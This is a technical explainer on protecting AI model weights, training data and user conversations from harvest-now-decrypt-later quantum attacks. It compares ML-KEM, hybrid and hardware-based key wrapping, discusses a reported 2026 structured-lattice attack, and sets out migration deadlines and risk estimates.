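| Weights, weaknesses shared with later models | 1 to 3 years* | Weak: attacks carry over between models of similar age |
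| Training methods and specially written examples | 1 to 3 years* | Moderate: Barbero and colleagues extracted examples from open models, and methods improve quickly |
| Weights that have memorized private material | As long as the material itself | Strong for some famous books; weak for private records |
| Licensed data | 2 to 5 years under many contracts; no fixed end for trade secrets | Common contract terms |
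| User conversations | 50 to 80 years* | Indirect: users' remaining lifetimes and the 72-year census rule |
| Medical records | The patient's lifetime plus 50 years | US law, where HIPAA applies |

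## What can replace RSA, and how long does the change take?

A company can stop relying on RSA by wrapping the key to a weights file with ML-KEM, with a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older method, or with another symmetric key that stays inside secure hardware. The file's AES-256 encryption doesn't need to change. All three options already exist, but NIST expects the worldwide move to post-quantum methods to take 10 to 20 years. No new method protects a copy that somebody has already taken.

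### Wrapping a key with ML-KEM

With RSA, the sender picks an AES key and encrypts it. ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM), which creates a random key that the sender cannot choose. Google Cloud lists its three operations:

1. Generation: the owner creates a private key and publishes the matching public key.
2. Encapsulation: the sender uses the public key to produce a random 32-byte secret and a ciphertext.
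3. Decapsulation: the owner uses the private key to recover the same secret from the ciphertext.

To wrap an existing AES key, the sender encrypts it with a key derived from the shared secret.

ML-KEM hides information behind small errors. For a toy version, do all the arithmetic modulo 97. The owner takes a public number, 37, a small private number, 2, and a small error, 1, and publishes 37 and 37 × 2 + 1 = 75. To send one bit, the sender picks three small numbers, here 3, −1 and 1, and computes

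u = 37 × 3 − 1 = 110, which leaves 13
v = 75 × 3 + 1 + 48 = 274, which leaves 80.

The sender adds 48, about half of 97, to send a 1 and adds nothing to send a 0. The owner computes v − 2u = 80 − 26 = 54. The large products cancel, leaving the 48 and a few small errors, so the owner knows the bit is 1. If the sender had sent a 0, the result would have been 6.

An attacker has to find a small number that gives nearly 75 when multiplied by 37. That is easy, but in ML-KEM-768 the private key consists of 768 small unknowns, linked by 768 equations modulo 3,329. Ordinary algebra would solve the equations if they had no errors, but because they do, an attacker has to find an unusually close point in a lattice (a regular grid of points) in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody knows how to do this quickly with Shor's algorithm.

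The real method sends 256 random bits, and both sides hash them to get the shared secret. The key's owner also repeats the sender's calculation to check the ciphertext. If the result doesn't match the ciphertext received, decapsulation gives an unrelated random value, so an attacker can't learn from malformed messages the way one can in a Bleichenbacher attack on RSA.

The standard, Alagic, Dang and colleagues (2024), *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard*, defines three versions, and the stronger ones are slower.

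| Method | Public key, bytes | Ciphertext, bytes | Meant to be at least as hard to break as |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 | 768 | AES-128 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | AES-192 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 | AES-256 |
| RSA-2048, for comparison | about 260 | 256 | – |

Google is testing ML-KEM for customers who import their own keys. According to IT Brief UK, a standard function called HKDF turns the shared secret that ML-KEM produces into an AES-256 key, which then encrypts the imported key. With ML-KEM-768, a wrapped 32-byte key would be about 1,150 bytes, including 28 bytes that AES needs to encrypt it and detect tampering. That is over four times the size of an RSA-2048 wrapped key, but the difference is negligible next to a 2-terabyte weights file.

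As with RSA, anyone who obtains an ML-KEM private key can unwrap every key wrapped with the matching public key.

### Why an attacker must break both parts of a hybrid

A hybrid runs two methods and combines their secrets. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) describes a general recipe that joins the two secrets end to end and feeds the result into a function that derives the final key. Suppose one secret comes from an elliptic curve and the other from ML-KEM. An attacker who breaks the curve still faces 2^256 possibilities for the ML-KEM secret, each leading to a different final key. An attacker who breaks only ML-KEM must still find the elliptic-curve secret.

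This works only if the final key depends on both secrets. If a company instead keeps two wrapped copies of the same AES key, one under ML-KEM and one under RSA so that older software still works, an attacker can ignore the ML-KEM copy and factor the RSA key. According to NIST's guidance on KEMs, quoted by Mattsson (2025) in *SP 800-227 is published*, a hybrid's security "crucially depends" on how it combines the parts.

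The common hybrids pair ML-KEM-768 with X25519, an elliptic-curve method. Google offers one of them, X-Wing, for wrapping keys, and many TLS connections use another. The NSA long discouraged hybrids, but Valsorda points out that its December advisory accepts them for key exchange. He takes this as a sign of how urgently the agency wants people to switch.

Recorded data stays secret until an attacker can break both parts of the hybrid. If somebody breaks ML-KEM in 2030 and a quantum computer breaks X25519 in 2035, the hybrid gives five more years of secrecy than ML-KEM alone. If ML-KEM instead lasts until 2045, X25519 adds nothing. The hybrid is therefore useful insurance against an early flaw in ML-KEM, but it can't keep conversations secret for 50 years if ML-KEM fails late in that period.

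Hybrids also make systems more complicated, which adds cost and can introduce new security flaws. Moody and colleagues expect most hybrids to be temporary, so their users would have to migrate again. Hybrids also require extra computation, but this matters little for a weights file because the owner wraps the file's key only occasionally.

### Symmetric keys in hardware

A company that encrypts and decrypts its own weights doesn't need public-key wrapping. It can generate a 256-bit wrapping key inside a tamper-resistant HSM and have the HSM use it to wrap and unwrap each file's AES key. AWS's key service already works this way with keys it generates itself. Moody and colleagues do not expect the post-quantum transition to require replacing NIST's symmetric standards.

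This option adds no new mathematical assumption, because the weights file already depends on AES-256. Anyone who breaks AES-256 can read the file however its key was wrapped.

But a symmetric wrapping key is harder to share. With public-key encryption, a backup server can hold only the public key. An intruder who takes over the server can steal new backups before they're encrypted, but can't unwrap the keys to old ones. With a symmetric key, the server must either hold a secret that opens the old backups or have the HSM do the wrapping. A customer in another country would also need to get the secret key, perhaps on a physical device, before receiving the weights.

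A system may also still use public-key methods in less obvious places. Some HSMs use RSA or elliptic curves to copy keys to a backup module. A cloud key service may send a file's unwrapped AES key to the customer over TLS, and anyone who records that connection and later breaks its key exchange will have the key. AWS has supported hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM on connections to its key service since 2025, which protects against this attack for customers whose software uses it.

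### The new attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several papers on lattice cryptography, produced with unreleased Claude models. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some problems related to ML-KEM. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, like the methods that broke one family of discrete-logarithm systems in 2013.

The attack exploits a pattern that designers built into ML-KEM to make it efficient. A general set of 768 equations in 768 unknowns has 589,824 coefficients. ML-KEM-768 builds all of them from 2,304 numbers, arranged in nine lists of 256, by shifting each list and changing some signs. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignore this pattern.

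A newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers reviewed the result. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, ignoring smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the length of each list, k is the number of blocks of unknowns, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. The attack gains its advantage as n grows. But ML-KEM keeps n fixed at 256 and gets stronger by raising k from 2 to 3 or 4.

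The attack is useless at these sizes. The group estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512, the weakest version, whereas Gidney's circuit for factoring RSA-2048 needs only about 2^33 Toffoli gates. The group recommends continuing the transition, because waiting would leave data protected by methods that a quantum computer could break far more easily.

Encouragingly, Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that three of the papers strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices. Valsorda finds it reassuring that AI laboratories are examining ML-KEM and that this is the best attack they have found. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said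 on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-KEM over the long run, although it still ranks the method among the strongest available. The Cryptography Incident Review Group considers it reasonable to expect the attack to improve soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time for very large inputs. Those attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

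Experts at first underestimated the methods that broke those discrete-logarithm systems, which is a reason not to dismiss these concerns. The comparison is imperfect because those methods were setting records within months, while Anthropic's attack would have to become more than 2^800 times more efficient just to match the known attacks on ML-KEM-512. But better mathematics could reduce the computation in large jumps. Since 2^1000 is 256 raised to the power 125, lowering that power to 16 would reduce the computation to 2^128, though nobody has published a way to do that.

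### Choosing a method for weights

The review group recommends using the highest security level that each application can support. For weights, that means ML-KEM-1024, which makes each wrapped key only 480 bytes longer than ML-KEM-768 does. The NSA's rules for national security systems already require ML-KEM-1024.

The group also encourages hybrids whose parts rely on different mathematics. ML-KEM could be paired with HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. NIST chose HQC as a backup and expected to finish the standard in 2027, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm*. HQC should also resist quantum computers, so if ML-KEM were broken, HQC would protect recorded data for longer than X25519 would.

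Another possible partner is an unstructured-lattice system such as FrodoKEM, whose public keys and ciphertexts are each about 15 kilobytes at its middle security level. That size is inconvenient for a web server that handles millions of short connections, and in 2022 NIST chose the more efficient design that became ML-KEM. But 15 kilobytes is negligible next to a weights file. The owner of a few very valuable files can use methods that would be too slow or bulky for the whole internet, though an HSM that supports them may be hard to find.

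Owners who already use ML-KEM don't need to hurry. Ryan warns that they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change than through the new attack. But NIST wants organisations that still use RSA to "aggressively accelerate" their move away from it, starting with their most important systems.

### What cloud key services offer

Google added ML-KEM-768, ML-KEM-1024 and X-Wing to its key service as a preview on 23 September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes*. InfoQ's *Google Cloud KMS Launches Post-Quantum KEM Support* (2025) reports that Google meant the feature to counter "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. Etemad (2026), in *Future-proofing data integrity*, announced general availability of ML-KEM in July 2026. A company can therefore encrypt a weights file itself and wrap the key with ML-KEM, without running its own HSM. Google also offers a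 tool that sorts a customer's public-key pairs by algorithm, which helps find any that still use RSA.

Azure Storage customers who manage their own keys still have to use RSA, but they can encrypt the weights before uploading them and wrap the key elsewhere. An attacker who factored the RSA key would then recover only encrypted weights.

### Government and company deadlines

| Who | What must happen | When |
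|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must use post-quantum methods | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare | Complete their migration | 2029 |
| The most important other US federal systems | Change key establishment | By 31 December 2030 |
| The most important other US federal systems | Change digital signatures | By 31 December 2031 |
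| Users of NIST's standards | Treat RSA as deprecated | After 2030 |
| Users of NIST's standards | Stop using RSA | After 2035 |

The US government set a general target of 2035 in a 2022 memorandum. President Trump brought part of it forward in June 2026 with Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). The new dates cover only "high value assets" and "high impact systems", and the 2035 goal still applies to the rest, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) describes the change more broadly, as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

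These federal deadlines don't directly bind an AI company, but they could affect one that sells to the government. The White House order calls for a rule requiring certain contractors to follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Officials must propose the rule by 19 December 2026. National security agencies have an earlier date for new purchases, 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography*, 2026). Owners of weights also have reason to check new hardware now, because the NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

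Under NIST's timetable, organisations may keep using a deprecated method if they accept the risk, but they may not use a disallowed one for the stated purpose. NIST had once planned to disallow RSA-2048 from 2031, so the current timetable gives its users more time to switch. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the final timetable deprecates RSA after 2030 at every approved key size, which makes it stricter on longer keys than the 2024 draft. Switching to RSA-4096 therefore gains no time. NIST signalled in December that it may shorten the timetable.

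### How long the work takes

Moody and colleagues base their estimate of 10 to 20 years on earlier changes of this kind. If the count starts in August 2024, when NIST published the ML-KEM standard, full adoption would come between 2034 and 2044. Software libraries and protocols have to support the new method first, then HSM makers have to upgrade or redesign their products, and then each organisation has to find every place where it uses the old method. The US Government Accountability Office reported in October that none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory steps it examined.

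A single company can move much faster because it controls its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their planned finish date from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their joint statement doesn't specify whether "systems" includes old checkpoints and backups, the copies most likely to have RSA-wrapped keys.

Rewrapping a million keys would take about 17 minutes at one millisecond per key. Most of the delay comes from finding the keys, updating the software that reads them and testing that every file still opens.

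A company can shorten its exposure by replacing RSA in key wrapping and key exchange before replacing it in signatures. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that NIST prioritizes the new key-establishment method for data that must stay secret for a long time. Signatures can wait longer because they don't keep recorded data secret.

A rule named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca adds the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years the migration will take. If the total exceeds the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists, the owner is already late. Migrating faster reduces the number of vulnerable copies that attackers can collect, though it won't shorten a 50-year secrecy period. A company that finishes in mid-2027 instead of at the end of 2030 stops producing vulnerable copies three and a half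 years earlier.

### What rewrapping cannot protect

The owner rewraps a file's key by unwrapping it with the RSA private key and wrapping it again with the new method. As with key changes on Azure, this protects only copies the owner still controls. Deleting the RSA private key doesn't protect stolen copies either, because an attacker who factors the public key can compute the private key.

Rewrapping can also fail to protect files that are stolen later. Suppose an attacker copies only the 256-byte wrapped key in 2026, and the company rewraps the same AES key with ML-KEM in 2027. If the attacker steals the encrypted file in 2028, they can still recover its AES key by breaking the old RSA key. To prevent this, the company has to choose a new AES key and re-encrypt the file, which takes about 17 minutes for a 2-terabyte file at 2 gigabytes per second.

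The owner then has to delete the old version from every backup, because an attacker could still steal it from one. The owner may be able to meet an official deadline without doing this. NIST's rules include a "legacy use" status that lets organisations keep decrypting old data with a method they can no longer use for new data. If NIST gives RSA that status, a company could stop using RSA for new files by the deadline and still have years of RSA-wrapped checkpoints in storage.

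## Which copies taken today are likely to be read in time?

An attacker who copies RSA-wrapped weights today almost certainly won't be able to read them within two years, but has a good chance of reading a company's medical training data while the patients still care about it. The risk to weights that must stay secret for fifteen years is in between, and depends mostly on when somebody builds a large quantum computer.

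### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems needing long-term confidentiality have to change their encryption well before large quantum computers exist. As an inequality, his rule for when a change comes too late is:

x + y > z,

where x is the secrecy period, y is the time the migration will take, and z is the time until somebody can break the old encryption, all in years.

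A company that will take y years to migrate away from RSA may still use it to encrypt a file the day before the migration ends, and that file must stay secret for another x years. If an attacker copies the file and can break RSA less than x + y years from now, the attacker can read it while it still needs to be secret.

Migration cannot change the encryption on a copy that somebody has already taken, so y no longer applies and the condition becomes x > z.

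Suppose a quantum computer can break RSA-2048 seven years from now. Weights copied today that must stay secret for two years are safe, because that period ends five years before the break. If the company keeps using RSA for another four years, its last RSA-wrapped weights must stay secret until year six, so they are safe by only one year. User conversations that must stay secret for fifty years are at risk in both cases.

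The break time z also has to include the time an attacker takes to reach a particular key. The 102,000-atom design takes 97 days to factor RSA-2048, so one such machine could factor fewer than four keys a year. The hundredth key on the list would not be factored for more than 26 years.

### The price of waiting

Recording encrypted data takes no codebreaking ability, as *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) points out, and storing it is very cheap.

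AWS charges $0.00099 per gigabyte per month for its cheapest archive, which suits data read less than once a year. Keeping a 2-terabyte weights file there would cost about $240 for ten years or $710 for thirty. AWS (2019) announced the same rate when it launched the service, so in seven years the price has fallen only through inflation.

A spy agency would presumably use its own equipment. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, put the price of magnetic tape at $5.25 per terabyte, or $10.50 for the weights file, and cite a shelf life of more than 50 years. The price excludes the tape drives, the building and the staff.

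They also estimated the cost of storing one percent of a year's internet traffic, which is about 88 exabytes. That is equal to 44 million copies of the weights file. At cloud prices, storing it would cost about $1.1 billion a year, which a large state could afford. Storing only AI companies' files would cost a tiny fraction of that.

### Getting the right recording

These figures leave out the cost of intercepting the traffic, which Blanco-Romero and colleagues did not try to estimate. An eavesdropper needs access to the right cable, or to a telecoms company that carries the traffic, during the transfer. They also have to record the connection's opening messages, about 2 kilobytes in all, because the session keys in TLS 1.3 depend on the exact bytes of those messages. Without them, the eavesdropper can't decrypt the remaining 2 terabytes.

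Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested whether the rest of the attack would work. They recorded connections between programs on their own computer, and altered the software to reveal the secret numbers that a quantum computer would have to find. They then used those numbers to decrypt the recordings with ordinary tools. This worked for two versions of TLS, the related protocol QUIC, and SSH, which people use to log in to remote machines and copy files. Unlike real connections, theirs lost no data, but the experiment makes it hard to argue that some practical detail of the protocols would protect a recorded transfer.

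A thief who has copied a stored file and its wrapped key also needs the RSA public key. Companies rarely treat public keys as secret, but a company may never have published a key that it uses only for its own backups, in which case the thief must find it.

An eavesdropper can choose which connections to keep without decrypting them, because encryption hides the contents of a connection but not its size or the addresses at each end. TLS 1.3 usually reveals the server's name too, although the newer Encrypted Client Hello feature can hide it. A 2-terabyte transfer between two addresses that belong to an AI company would stand out. The eavesdropper couldn't tell whether it contained weights, training data or log files, but at $240 a decade they could afford to keep all three.

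The opening messages also show which key exchange the two machines chose. An eavesdropper can therefore discard connections that use ML-KEM and store only those that a quantum computer could decrypt. As more of the internet migrates to ML-KEM, the remaining connections take less storage to collect.

### The evidence that states collect encrypted data

The NSA said in its December advisory that adversaries are "already collecting" encrypted information to decrypt later. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, reports the warning but names no country or victim. In August 2023, the NSA and two other US agencies had said only that attackers could be doing this. The firmer wording may reflect new intelligence, or just the agency's wish to make people hurry.

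The rules for American agencies themselves are better documented. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*, intelligence agencies that pick up Americans' communications without a court order must generally delete them within five years. One of the exceptions covers "enciphered" communications.

The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) contain a similar exception for surveillance under Section 702, a law that lets the agency target foreigners abroad. The NSA may keep encrypted material as long as it is useful for codebreaking, and the five-year limit starts only when somebody decrypts it. If the agency collected a company's encrypted traffic in 2026 and decrypted it in 2040, it could keep the result until 2045.

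These rules establish what the NSA may keep, not what it has kept. Just Security's *The Latest Rules on How Long NSA Can Keep Americans’ Encrypted Data* argues that the agency probably collects whole classes of encrypted traffic or plans to, since it can't search an encrypted message for a target's email address. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency can also select traffic by network address. The article acknowledges that whoever wrote the rules may only have wanted to secure the authority for later. It also quotes Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, who told an oversight board in 2014 that Section 702 collection is targeted, not bulk.

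The clearest case of a state reading old recordings is from the 1940s. In 1943 US Army codebreakers began work on a store of encrypted Soviet telegrams, a project later called Venona. In December 1946 they read a message from 1944 that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb, and the project continued until 1980. They succeeded because the Soviet side had reused key material that was safe to use only once, not by waiting for a better computer. But Venona shows that a state will keep ciphertext for decades when it badly wants the contents.

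The most likely collector of an American AI company's traffic is a foreign state, and there is less public evidence about collection by foreign states. Blanco-Romero and colleagues mention Russia's Yarovaya laws, which make telecoms companies pay for collecting traffic. None of this evidence shows that anyone has recorded an AI company's encrypted weights. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a passive tap on a cable leaves no trace for the victim to find.

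### Four copies and three dates

Suppose an attacker made four copies in December 2026 and has everything needed to decrypt them except the keys. Three dates for breaking RSA-2048 cover most of the plausible range:

- 2060, when the cost of running the number field sieve falls to $31 billion at the recent hardware trend;
- 2033, an early quantum date, which Project Eleven uses as its baseline;
- 2050, a late quantum date, chosen because the experts in the Global Risk Institute's survey left a 30 to 49 percent chance that no such machine would exist within 15 years.

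The table uses different dates for a 256-bit elliptic curve, on the assumption that a quantum computer breaks it in 2030 or 2047, three years before RSA-2048. Ordinary computers would take much longer. If a GPU could do ten billion steps a second, a million GPUs would do about 2^78 steps in a year, while the best published attack needs 2^128. The cost per step would have to halve 50 times to close that gap, which would take until about 2110 at the same hardware trend.

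| Copy taken in December 2026 | Secret until | Published classical methods | Early quantum date | Late quantum date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under RSA-2048, 2 years | 2028 | safe by 32 years | safe by 5 years | safe by 22 years |
| Weights under RSA-2048, 15 years | 2041 | safe by 19 years | readable 8 years too soon | safe by 9 years |
| Medical training data under RSA-2048, 30 years | 2056 | safe by 4 years | readable 23 years too soon | readable 6 years too soon |
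| Weights sent under a 256-bit curve, 15 years | 2041 | safe by about 70 years | readable 11 years too soon | safe by 6 years |

**Weights, two years.** All three dates come far too late for the attacker. The sieve would become affordable by the end of 2028 only if its cost halved about every five weeks. A quantum attack would require going from today's machines to a full-scale one in two years, which is faster than even the optimists expect. This conclusion assumes that nobody has a secret method about a million times cheaper than the sieve, which would immediately bring the key within a $31 billion budget.

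If the weights must stay secret for fifteen years, whether a copy taken today is read in time depends on when a quantum computer can break RSA. The survey's experts on average thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist by about 2041. The chance that somebody reads this file is lower, since the attacker must also have access to the machine and choose this key over others. Cheaper chips alone would not let an attacker factor the key in time, because the cost of the sieve would have to halve every nine months.

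The fifteen-year period is the more doubtful assumption, because it makes sense only for a model that has memorized private material or has a dangerous ability that open models will still lack in 2041.

If medical training data must stay secret for thirty years, both quantum dates fall within that period. Thirty years is toward the low end of the 25 to 50 that Blanco-Romero and colleagues use for health records. The classical date falls only four years after the period ends, and the uncertainty in the hardware trend is larger than that. If the sieve's cost halved every 18 months instead of every 20, it would become affordable just before the period ends.

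But "affordable" there means $31 billion for one key, and it is hard to imagine anybody paying that for a set of medical records. At the same trend, an attacker willing to spend $1 million would have to wait about 59 years. So in practice the records stay secret only if no large quantum computer appears before 2056, or if the people who own one never attack this key. The second could happen while such machines are scarce, but it becomes less plausible if companies start renting them out.

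**A transfer under a 256-bit curve.** Judging by published mathematics, this copy is the safest of the four against ordinary computers, and quantum computers will probably break it first. The unpublished weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found matter more. They would have to reduce the work from 2^128 steps to about 2^78 to bring the cost of the attack within $31 billion today.

Valsorda thinks there may already be an attack that works but that few organisations can afford. He notes that the US agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread threat" does not rule this out. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. They can both be right, since Valsorda is inferring from the wording of official documents and the experts are describing what anybody has shown.

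If Valsorda is right, a state might be able to read such a transfer within two years. This is the only one of the four copies whose weights could plausibly leak while they still had commercial value. A company can find out fairly easily whether it is exposed by checking whether its connections combine the curve with ML-KEM, which avoids this problem.

The protocol a company used to send the file also affects how soon a recorded copy could be read. A TLS connection makes one key exchange at the start and derives all its later keys from it, so an attacker who breaks that exchange gets the whole transfer. SSH can repeat the exchange during a transfer. In one test by Blanco-Romero and colleagues, a 5-megabyte transfer used 37 exchanges, and the recording grew by only 2.1 percent. If a company repeated the exchange after every gigabyte, an attacker would have to break 2,000 of them to get all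 the weights. At ten days each on a machine like the 26,000-atom design, that would take about 55 years. A mathematical shortcut that made each exchange quick to break would remove most of this advantage.

### Is harvesting worth an attacker's trouble?

Most weights copied today probably won't be worth decrypting by 2033. If the computation needed to match a model keeps falling sixfold a year, it will have fallen by a factor of about 280,000 by then, and matching a model that cost $78 million to train would cost about $280. This extends an uncertain trend a long way. But even if the computation fell only threefold a year, the cost would be about $36,000, and an attacker with a working quantum computer would have better uses for the machine.

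Breaking in is also quicker than recording ciphertext and waiting to decrypt it, and RAND scores it as more likely to succeed. It can yield readable weights while they are still valuable. A state that wants a rival's newest model would be foolish to rely on a recording it may be able to read in 2033.

Both arguments are strong for commercial weights but much weaker for data about people. Better algorithms don't make a diagnosis easier to reproduce. An intruder can take only what the company still has, whereas a recording made in 2026 survives after the company deletes the original. Nobody can know in 2026 which patients or chatbot users in a dataset will be ministers or generals in 2050, so a spy agency has a reason to keep the whole dataset.

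Storage is so cheap that the agency doesn't need a good reason to keep a recording. If it already has access to the cable, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a recording will someday be worth $1 million justifies spending $240 to store it for ten years. Decryption is the expensive step, and the agency can wait to decide whether to attempt it until it knows what a machine costs to run and what the recording might contain.

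A company that can't replace all its RSA-wrapped keys at once should therefore start with the keys that protect user conversations and medical records. It should leave the keys for old checkpoints until later, unless it has reason to think those checkpoints have memorized such data.
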